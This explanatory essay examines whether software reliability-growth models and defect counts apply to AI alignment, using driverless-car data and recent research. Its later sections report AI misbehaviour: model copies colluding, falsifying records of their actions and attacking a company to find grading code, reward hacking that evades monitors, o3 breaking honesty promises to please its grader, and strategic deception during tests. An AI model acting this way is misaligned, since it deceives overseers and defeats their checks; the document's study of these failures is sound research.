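Networks also have the advantage that a correction can carry over to cases that nobody included. The payroll correction repairs only one comparison, and if another programmer made the same mistake in the holiday rules, someone has to find and fix that separately. In networks, ROME changed the answer to 99.1% of rewordings, and retraining on part of a failure group corrected many of the other images in the group, though some of that gain may have come from retraining itself.

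The strongest evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure in open models with two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, hallucination and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each attempt, an agent had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and then received the model's scores on three to five tests of the failure. The agents could not use a stronger model to produce the training examples, and mostly built them from the outputs of the model being trained.

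For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Each test measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is the maximum, counts as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method was disqualified if it clearly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

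For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all comparisons they reduced the failure in longer conversations designed to provoke it. But when the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

The failures became less common but did not disappear. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The check on other abilities covered only three areas and compared average scores, so it could miss regressions offset by gains elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so it is unclear how much of each failure was removed and how much was suppressed.

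The researchers note that reducing one failure can worsen another. In a further experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures at once and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. The model to be corrected was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a test of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

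This procedure requires a good test for each failure, in place of the specification, but it doesn't require locating or counting faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research involves vaguer tasks whose results are hard to check, and that automated work on them could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

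## Whether trained models show reliability growth

A correction can reduce one kind of failure without making the system more reliable overall. For written code, engineers look for overall improvement with a reliability growth model. They record failures as they correct the underlying faults, fit a curve with a declining failure rate to the record, and extend the curve to forecast the rate after further testing.

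The Goel–Okumoto model is one of the simplest. It gives the expected number of failures by time t as

μ(t) = N · (1 − e^(−bt)),

where N is the number of failures we would expect if testing and correction went on forever, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. The slope of this curve is the failure rate,

λ(t) = N · b · e^(−bt).

This is Lyu's sum over faults when every fault has the same rate. With N = 100 and b = 0.1 per week, testers start by seeing ten failures a week. After ten weeks they have seen about 63 in total, and the rate has fallen to 3.7 a week. In practice they don't know N or b, so they choose the values that best fit the failures seen so far.

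Real faults have very different rates, and the Musa–Okumoto model allows for this with a decline that slows down:

λ(t) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt),

where λ₀ is the failure rate at the start and θ sets how much each correction lowers it. After long testing the rate is close to 1/(θt), which is the k/t law with k = 1/θ. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which reviews growth models for forecasting outages of machine-learning services, notes that they typically assume a finite number of faults. The Musa–Okumoto model has no such limit, and its expected number of failures keeps rising for as long as testing continues.

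### Driverless cars in California

Most AI developers keep their failure records private. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every disengagement, which is when the car's software hands over control or the safety driver takes it. The cars combine trained networks with ordinary code, and companies update the software during testing, so a falling disengagement rate would not by itself show that the networks had improved.

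Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, fitted the Musa–Okumoto and Gompertz models to disengagement records from Waymo, covering more than 1.4 million miles, and Cruise, covering about 141,000. The Gompertz model is an S-shaped curve in which failures accumulate slowly at first, then faster, and finally level off at a fixed total. Musa–Okumoto fitted better, with a standard error of about 2.5 for each company, compared with 5.7 and 7.6 for Gompertz.

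Merkel then used only the first two-thirds of the months to predict the rest. The fitting procedure produced no plausible Gompertz curve. The Musa–Okumoto curve predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, but Merkel judged the later data broadly consistent with it.

Hong, Min and colleagues had more detailed records for *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), because from December 2017 companies reported the exact date of each disengagement. They modelled two years of data from four companies and adjusted for the miles each car drove. They added the Weibull model, which replaces bt in the Goel–Okumoto formula with bt^c, and a spline, which is a curve with no fixed shape. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), Pan, Hong and Xie reanalysed the same records with a simpler model, in which each company's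 rate changes by a constant percentage every month. The last column of the table gives their estimates.

| Company | Disengagements | Thousands of miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Best standard model | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | 0.083 | Gompertz | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | 0.120 | Gompertz | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | 0.225 | Weibull | −13.6% |
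| Zoox | 58 | 98 | 0.593 | Musa–Okumoto, with a constant rate | +0.8% |

Hong and colleagues concluded that the cars were becoming more reliable overall, with only Zoox's rate staying flat. Pan and colleagues are more cautious about Waymo. The variance of its monthly counts was about twice what purely random events would produce. Once we adjust for this, the data fit anything from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1%. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the same adjustment, although all of Pony AI's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

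It is also unclear from the records which model to use for a forecast. Hong and colleagues compared models by AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters; lower scores are better. For Waymo, Gompertz (2,769.70) and Musa–Okumoto (2,769.78) were nearly tied, but their forecasts differ greatly. With the published parameters, the Gompertz rate falls from about 0.056 disengagements per thousand miles at the end of the study to 0.011 two years later, about a fivefold drop. A Musa–Okumoto rate could at most halve over those two years, because the elapsed time only doubles. The spline scored 2,756.21, much better than either, so Waymo's rate probably had ups and downs that no standard growth curve follows.

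### What a disengagement measures

Disengagements depend on the safety driver's judgement as well as the car's failures, since a cautious driver may take over when nothing would have gone wrong and a distracted one may miss a real danger. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn that these errors can change as the car improves. Drivers who come to trust the car may pay less attention and take over less often when they should. The disengagement rate would then fall partly because supervision had got worse. They add that judging companies by this rate would give them a reason to lower it rather than to make the cars safer.

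The state has also lost confidence in disengagement reports. In *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California*, the California DMV says companies do not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, and proposes to replace the reports with other measures. According to The Robot Report, the new rules call for data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

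Crashes are closer to what passengers care about. Waymo's figures through June 2026 cover about 271 million driverless miles. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have over the same distance. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies that about three happened. At 170 million miles, Waymo had reported 92% fewer. With so few crashes, the change from 92% to 95% is almost no evidence that the rate fell. Crashes in which an airbag deployed are more common, at roughly 80, and the reduction in those was 83% at 170 million miles and 82% at 271 million.

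These records are good evidence of a low crash rate on the roads where Waymo operates, which are all pre-mapped and urban (Quartz, 2026). Reliability growth is hard to infer from them because the totals are cumulative, the company has added cities along the way, and the figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

### A part that declines and a part that does not

Reliability growth models for code usually let the failure rate fall towards zero. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, doubt that this holds for AI, because an algorithm may contain errors that nobody can remove. They cite Bastani and Chen (1990), who in *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs* separated failures caused by bugs, which debugging makes rarer, from failures caused by "intrinsic faults", the limitations of the methods an AI program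 relies on.

Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, worked this out for programs that plan routes, for example for a combat aircraft avoiding radar. Such a program has to answer quickly, so it uses rules of thumb, and these sometimes produce a bad route even if the code has no bugs. On mission number i, the probability of failure is approximately

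λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θi) + h + m,

where the first term comes from bugs, h is the probability that a rule of thumb fails, and m is the probability that the program misses its deadline. Suppose that bugs cause a failure on 10% of missions at first, that θ is 1, and that h and m add up to 2%. The total falls from 12% to 3% after 90 missions and to 2.1% after 990. From then on, perfect debugging could gain only another 0.1 percentage points. A faster computer would lower m but not h.

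Trained neural networks, which Chen and colleagues did not have in mind, also have failures that no correction would stop, such as those on ambiguous handwritten digits. Many other failures are permanent only for a given set of weights, and a network trained on more data may avoid them. Bastani and Chen allowed for something similar in programs whose stored knowledge grows. The constant part of a network's failure rate can therefore drop when developers replace the model.

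Waymo's later test records seem to include both disengagements that became rarer over time and disengagements that did not. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) sorts disengagements in San Francisco by reported cause, for cars that entered service between April 2019 and November 2022. In one group of these cars, disengagements due to software discrepancies became much rarer after about six months. Perception disengagements, in which a camera, lidar or radar failed to detect objects accurately, settled at a nearly constant rate after about 100 days. They even became more frequent per mile in cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles.

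This could mean that engineers were correcting the code while the trained networks stayed as unreliable as before. But a perception failure can also come from a worn or dirty sensor, and the records omit the software version each car was running. The standard growth model fitted the software failures so poorly that Jäger and colleagues made no forecast.

### Correcting a system or replacing it

After the comparison sign in the payroll program is changed, every other line still does what it did before. When developers retrain a network, all the weights can change. A curve through the failure rates of successive models therefore describes how well the developers are doing. It can forecast how good their next model will be if they keep working the same way, but it doesn't establish that any particular model is reliable. For example, OpenAI's models had been improving for years when an update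 made GPT-4o sycophantic.

Pan and colleagues would still use growth models for trained models. They treat each retraining as a repair, record which version was running at each failure, and compare the failure rate before and after. They also hold that evidence for a system's reliability no longer holds once the model, its data or its tools change. Their example of such a repair record is an experiment by Faddi and colleagues, who attacked an image classifier with altered pictures and repeatedly retrained it. Growth models tracked the failures better when they included the strength of the attack and the training settings. Accuracy could fall and then recover during the experiment, which a curve that only rises cannot represent.

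Whether evidence gathered before an update still applies matters most for rare failures. Merkel cites a calculation that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers, and doubts that any company could leave its software unchanged for that long. If every update reset the mileage count to zero, the fleet would never complete the test.

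An assessor can keep some of the old evidence by using it as a prior belief about the new system. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million, because the method assumes the worst about everything the prior leaves open. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing high confidence on simple safety mechanisms, such as one that stops the car, that contain no trained network and can be verified in the ordinary way. If such a mechanism stays the same when the company replaces a network, the evidence about the mechanism's design remains valid, though the new network may put it in situations that the old one did not.

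For the network itself, a tester can compare the old and new versions on the same inputs. Wherever they give the same answer, the new one fails only if the old one did, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of inputs on which the answers differ.

If 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of 0.1% on an old classifier's failure rate, and the new classifier answers differently on 2% of inputs, the new limit is 2.1%. The comparison is cheap because it needs no correct labels, but even a modest number of changed answers raises the limit far above the old one. The method hardly works for chatbots, because two versions rarely word an answer the same way. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) adds that changes to a service's configuration, not only to the model, can make earlier evidence less relevant.

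### Testing time and training data

Developers do see errors fall as they train new networks on more data. Neural scaling laws describe this with power laws, in which a network's average loss falls as the amount of data, parameters or computation grows. The k/t law is also a power law, with testing time in place of data and an exponent of −1. If error falls as data to the power −α, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much data:

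| Rule | Effect of doubling the testing or data | Needed to halve the error | Needed to reduce it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| k/t | −50% | 2 times | 10 times |
| Power of −0.5 | −29% | 4 times | 100 times |
| Power of −0.1 | −7% | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

Brady and colleagues derived the k/t law to explain why large programs improve so slowly, but its exponent of −1 gives a faster decline than an exponent of −0.1.

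However, the k/t law describes how often a program fails, while loss is an average over all the words a model predicts. Suppose two models always pick the word to which they give the highest probability. The first gives the right word a probability of 60% every time, so its loss is 0.51 and it is never wrong. The second gives the right word 95% in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth it gives the right word only 1% and a wrong word far more. Its loss is also 0.51, but it is wrong 10% of the time. A lower loss usually comes with fewer failures, but we cannot work out from the loss alone how many failures occur, or which ones.

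Exponents near −0.1 also come from earlier language models, where researchers added data without changing the training method. Developers keep changing the method, so the small exponent is a bad guide to how quickly new models improve. Any faster improvement still comes from replacing old models with new ones, and the reliability of each new model is a separate question.

### How far the four assumptions hold

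Bishop and Bloomfield could guarantee reliability growth from very little information because they made four assumptions about faults and corrections. These assumptions hold to different degrees for trained networks.

Assumption (a), that correcting one fault leaves the others unchanged, matters most when it fails. Retraining can change answers anywhere, and a long series of direct edits can ruin a model. In the bound N/(eT), T is the time during which the uncorrected faults stayed the same, so a correction that may have altered them all resets T to zero and leaves no bound. Reliability can still grow if corrections remove more failures than they add, but developers of networks have to measure this after every change. The assumption holds for corrections outside the weights, such as a fix to the serving code, and nearly holds for corrections to a stored fact that the system looks up only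 when a question calls for it.

Whether assumption (b), a stable operational profile, holds depends more on how a system is used than on the technology. A network that inspects one type of part in a factory may see the same distribution of images for years. A chatbot's users keep finding new uses for it, and some of them search for inputs that make it fail. Such changes affect written code too. Brady and colleagues prove that a program retains as many faults as the tests it has passed allow, and any of these may surface when people start using the program differently.

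Assumption (c), that different faults cause failures on separate inputs, is hard even to state for a network because there is no agreed way to tell one fault from another. The substitutes are failure groups for images and named categories for language models, and both seem to overlap. Measuring the failure rate directly doesn't require this assumption, since the calculation doesn't involve faults.

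Assumption (d) is that someone notices every failure and corrects the fault straight away. Driverless car crashes come close to meeting the first half, because companies testing in California must report them within ten days. A chatbot's false statements often go unnoticed, and users may reward a failure, as they probably did when they gave a thumbs-up to GPT-4o's flattery. The second half fails because a correction to the weights usually waits for the next round of training. If a service answers a billion queries a day, a failure with a probability of one in a million happens a thousand times a day. If the correction takes two months, the factor d in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, which allows for late corrections, is about 60,000.

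### When testers stop finding faults

A growth curve that flattens out looks like success. Yoav Hollander, who helped to develop a standard method for verifying chip designs, offers three explanations for why the discovery of new bugs might level off although testers are still working hard and inventively:

- The remaining risk is low enough to accept.
- The testing process is stuck. It may be missing whole kinds of situation, or the tests may have some telltale feature that the system responds to.
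- The system is adapting strategically to the tests, for example by interfering with the tools that carry them out.

The first two apply to any complex system, and Hollander adds the third for highly capable AI. More than one can be true at once. A growth model cannot distinguish between them, because it is fitted only to the failures that testers recorded and would produce the same curve in all three cases.

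To tell the first explanation from the second, a company can bring in new testers with different habits, who often find faults that the earlier testers missed. This does less to rule out the third explanation, because a system that recognises tests may recognise the new ones too. Hollander warns that the remaining faults turn up in ever more obscure places in ordinary systems as well, so this pattern is not a sign of concealment. The k/t law predicts it, since testers remove the frequent faults first.

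For the third explanation, Hollander suggests giving saved earlier versions of the model tests they have never encountered. He argues that a model has to learn strategic deception step by step, so an earlier version may be clumsy at it. Testers could look for a difference between the model's behaviour in tests and elsewhere that appears during training and then grows. This works only if the developers saved versions often enough to catch the change and can observe the model when it does not take the situation for a test.

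## What software defect rates can say about the difficulty of alignment

An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend, in every situation where they use it. Experience with software and other engineering has led some writers to conclude that alignment is unachievable, and others to expect that finding and fixing problems one by one will be enough. A third group thinks software is the wrong comparison.

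### The pessimistic argument

The pessimistic argument has four steps:

1. Even the most careful programmers leave some faults in a large program.
2. AI systems are far larger than ordinary programs, so they contain more faults.
3. In a powerful enough system, a single fault could be disastrous.
4. Safe AI is therefore out of reach.

Arguments close to defect-density reasoning appear in writing for the general public. One version starts from the observation that any line of an ordinary program may contain a mistake, and moves to the question of what we can expect of far more advanced products whose workings nobody can review or patch.

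In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) also defends the conclusion, but with a different argument. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and sets out to show rigorously, with proofs where possible, that people cannot fully control it. He accepts that a simple program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, can be completely safe, but points out that safety is hard to measure even in ordinary software. He does hold something like step 3, since he writes that for threats to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety".

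Step 1 is true of most large programs. Step 2 depends on what we count as size. One of Cobb and Mills's carefully built products had about 0.1 failures per thousand lines after deployment. If we treat this as a fault density and count each weight as a line, the roughly seven billion weights of Llama-7B would contain about 700,000 faults, and Karpathy's 200 lines of code for training a language model would contain 0.02. Neither number describes a trained network's behaviour, and larger networks usually fail less on a given task.

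Besides a fault, step 3 requires an input that activates it, a resulting failure that does serious harm, and safeguards that all miss the failure. Engineers duplicate critical parts so that one failure isn't enough to cause harm. If a car has two steering motors and each fails on one trip in 10,000, both fail on the same trip about once in 100 million trips, provided they fail independently. AI safeguards may not fail independently. Kelly and colleagues found that different models often fail on the same question, so a model that monitors another may miss mistakes it would make itself.

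A better pessimistic argument would start from a failure rate. Suppose a system answers a billion queries a day and causes a disaster once in a trillion queries. Over ten years it answers 3.65 trillion, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − e^(−3.65) ≈ 97%.

If the rate is a thousand times lower, the chance is about 0.4%. We can't determine which of these rates is closer to the truth from a fault count or any feasible amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini's work on the limits of testing therefore supports a weaker conclusion than step 4. People may be unable to show by testing that a powerful system is safe enough, even if it is.

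### The optimistic argument

Nicholas Decker, who blogs about economics, compares AI to aviation. He argues that flying became safe because people fixed particular problems, not because they had a grand theory of why aircraft crash. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require inspections that prevent similar crashes. Engineers also test aircraft before anything goes wrong, build in redundancy and watch for warning signs. Decker thinks AI misbehaviour also consists of particular problems, and that researchers won't discover anything deep about them without working on the actual systems. He concludes that we should expect alignment to happen by default, and he sees little point in pausing AI development to research it first.

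The blogger Scott Alexander replies with a thought experiment. Slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength, and they aren't worried because beatings have solved every problem so far. But Decker behaves well because the demons can punish him, so they can't use his good record to predict what the copies will do once they can no longer be punished.

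Decker could answer that an AI system has no more wish to escape than an aircraft does, but Alexander cites as evidence against this a July 2026 incident that METR investigated. OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking problems, some of which were impossible to solve. About 1,200 copies, each supposed to work alone, set up a shared message board and looked for ways to cheat. METR found that 96 of them had falsified records of their own actions. More than 90% of the copies on the board at the time joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face to find the code that would score their answers. According to Alexander, the models had already been through ordinary alignment training, including training for honesty.

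Copies of an AI model can share a flaw, just as all aircraft of one design have the same weak part, but aircraft do not organise themselves or tamper with the evidence. Alexander thinks the models in the incident wanted to do well on the task, and the incident doesn't show that they wanted freedom. He places AI somewhere between aircraft and people. He also notes early research suggesting that bad habits learned in this kind of training do not immediately spread to very different settings.

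Another weakness in the comparison with metal is that a model can learn from inspections. Developers often penalise a model when an automated monitor catches it reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. The number of known problems then falls even though the model is no more honest.

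Yoav Hollander, the verification engineer who offered three readings of a plateau in bug discovery, agrees with Decker about most cases but not about the most dangerous one. He arranges misalignments along a spectrum, from rewards that measure the wrong thing, through wrongly learned goals and reasoning that excuses a bad action, to strategic deception. He argued in 2026 that most misalignments seen so far are like bugs, because testers can find them and developers can fix them.

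The fix is often to improve the specification. Hollander's example is a delivery robot that stopped and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing. Nobody had specified that standing still could be unsafe, because nobody had thought of it. He distinguishes such cases from a lack of ability, as when a medical AI misses a rare disease that was absent from its training.

Strategic deception is different because the system adapts to the tests. Hollander is much less sure that his field's methods will help with it, and he thinks it may carry most of the risk. If it does, a falling count of misalignments may matter as little as removing Adams's rarest faults.

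### Whether software is the right comparison

Boyd Kane argued in 2025 that people who have learned how software bugs work are badly prepared to understand AI. He lists five beliefs that he considers true of software and false of systems like ChatGPT:

1. *Vulnerabilities come from mistakes in the code.* In AI, Kane says, they usually come from the training data, and from large parts of it rather than any single item. He is mostly right about the source, although some of the faults that made Claude's answers worse were in ordinary code. But large parts of the data aren't always necessary, since Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to plant an unwanted behaviour.
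2. *Careful reading will reveal the bug.* Kane calculates that one popular dataset would take a person more than 85,000 years to read, and he thinks nobody can deduce which data caused a behaviour. Reading everything is indeed hopeless. But OpenAI did trace the goblin habit to one particular reward.
3. *A bug stays fixed.* After developers retrain a model, the old behaviour may return on a prompt that nobody tested. Deeb and Roger's unlearning experiments support Kane here, since retraining on some of the "forgotten" facts brought back others. Bugs can return in ordinary software too, and Kane himself mentions the tests that programmers write to prevent this.
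4. *The same program does the same thing every time.* Kane concedes that this is technically true of a network that receives exactly the same prompt. His real point is that tiny changes to a prompt can change the answer, and Angell and colleagues did find large effects from rewording alone. A payroll program also treats 39 and 40 hours differently, but a programmer can read in the code where the boundary is.
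5. *A specification written in advance leads to software that meets it.* Kane says developers can meet narrow, testable requirements, such as speaking English, but can't guarantee that a chatbot will never tell someone to commit a crime. Testing can't give such a guarantee for a large program either. Programmers can sometimes prove that code meets an exact specification, but similar proofs exist only for small networks and precisely stated requirements.

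Most of these differences are real but smaller than Kane suggests. He acknowledges that his claims about software do not hold for distributed systems, parallel code and complicated interactions between software and people.

David Manheim argues that a trained model is not software at all. A video meeting depends on software, but people don't usually look in the program's code for the reason a meeting went badly. Software also creates and runs a model, but the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, are not instructions that anyone wrote. Critics reply that producing an answer consists entirely of running software, and that ordinary programs also contain data, behave randomly and resist repair. The disagreement is partly about the word "software", and both sides can accept that fixing the code around a model is a different task from changing its weights.

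Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, objects to borrowing intuitions from rocketry and computer security. Others who share his view point out that a network usually still works after developers double its size or its training data, whereas a rocket with fuel tanks twice as large would explode. The usual answer is that this concerns what a network can do, while alignment concerns what it does with its abilities. A rocket whose engines work perfectly will still miss the moon if someone doubles the thrust in one manoeuvre. Some small changes also break networks, since removing a single parameter known as a super weight can ruin everything a model writes.

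In another reply to Manheim, the writer draws on experience with complex hardware and software. Nobody fully understands such systems, and engineers never find the cause of some rare bugs, so they treat the system as a black box and measure how often it fails. This method carries over to AI almost unchanged, and its arithmetic certainly does. The writer's one exception is that several AI systems might conspire to fail together. The writer recommends breaking a complex AI system into simpler ones that fail independently.

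### Many faults or one disposition

All three arguments depend on how far failures share a cause. Step 2 of the pessimistic argument adds up separate faults, and Decker expects to remove separate problems one at a time. Black-box testing works best when success in one situation is good evidence about others. But dangerous misbehaviour might come from a general disposition, a tendency that affects what a system does in many situations.

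Suppose two systems each face 1,000 kinds of situation. The first has a 0.1% chance of failing in each kind, independently of the others. The second has a 0.1% chance of having a disposition that makes it fail in all of them.

| | Independent faults | One disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of kinds it fails in | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that it fails in none | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that it fails in all 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% |

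The average is the same in both cases, but only the disposition could make every safeguard fail at once.

Reward-seeking is one candidate for such a disposition. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to work out what its grader (the scoring procedure) rewards and do that. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

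Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it believes each prefers. They make two copies of the model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy learns that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the second learns the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap near zero.

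The documents have to contrast the grader's wishes with another party's, because in early trials with documents about only one party's wishes, models often assumed that the others wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, it correctly identified the party each model was trying to please.

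They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while their preferences among the other parties changed little. In a separate test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by being dishonest. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

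| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The later version was therefore more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and much less honest when it believed the grader wanted dishonesty. A test that rewards honesty would make the later version look like an improvement.

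The coding tests measured three unrelated matters of style, and their results were highly correlated, as we would expect from a shared disposition. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, because a model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. They also can't rule out that something in the invented documents favoured one party.

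The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

Researchers can also look for shared dispositions by checking whether models that do well on one alignment test also do well on others. PaperAgent's *What Drives AI Model Evolution?* reports that OpenAI compared 13 of its models on 33 such tests and found weak positive correlations. We would expect strong correlations if a single disposition determined the results, and none if the faults were entirely separate. Even the weak correlations may partly reflect that newer models are better trained in every way.

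### How a trait spreads in training

A disposition can become common even though nobody rewards it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, for example 1 if the answer is sycophantic and 0 if it is not. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

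change in T = covariance of ω and s,

which is the average of ω · s minus the average of ω times the average of s. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The average of ω · s is 0.6, the average of ω is 1 and the average of s is 0.5, so the trait rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60% of answers. The trait need not cause the reward. It spreads if it tends to occur in the answers that training makes more likely.

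Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. If most of the suggestions are right, answers that follow them earn more reward, and the model may learn to follow wrong ones too. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 10% to 90% and measured how much wrong suggestions influenced the model during training. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

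The equation is true by definition for any trait that can be read from the answer alone, so the test was whether a limited sample gives accurate estimates. Because the calculation uses the model's probabilities after the training step, it can explain a change that has happened, but forecasting one requires further assumptions about which answers training will make more likely.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

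A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives one reason training might favour reward-seeking. If training covers 100 kinds of task, a model can practise a trick that works in only one of them during 1% of training, but it can practise asking what the grader will check during all of it. This favours reward-seeking only if the habit carries over from one task to another and gives the model some advantage. The toy model also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does not improve performance through reward-seeking, an assumption its creator considers unrealistic.

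If the prediction is right, adding new tasks to training in order to correct individual failures could strengthen a disposition that causes others.

### Why a shared disposition defeats a fault count

A defect count can be far higher than the number of separate fixes a model needs. Suppose testers find 300 ways in which a model cheats on coding tasks. If all of them come from a tendency to please the grader, a single change might end them all.

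Hu and colleagues achieved something like this in small models. During training, they confined what the model learned from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, which they deleted afterwards. This could also prevent cheating that their simple monitors missed. Because they chose in advance where the unwanted behaviour would go, they didn't have to search all the weights for it.

Good dispositions may spread as well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The models improved on a broad range of alignment tests beyond the training tasks. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with one open model but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that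 their training examples were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

A count can also be far too low. If the developers train the model on each of the 300 cases until it stops cheating in all of them, the count falls to zero. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, such training may change only what the model believes graders reward in those cases. The tendency to please the grader would then remain, and the model might still cheat wherever it expects the grader to miss it.

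Bishop and Bloomfield's bound can't make the defect count useful here. With one remaining fault (N) and a million hours of use (T), the bound N/(eT) gives at most one failure in about 2.7 million hours. But if the model was supervised for all of those hours and the disposition matters only without supervision, then T is zero for the situations that matter, and the formula gives no bound.
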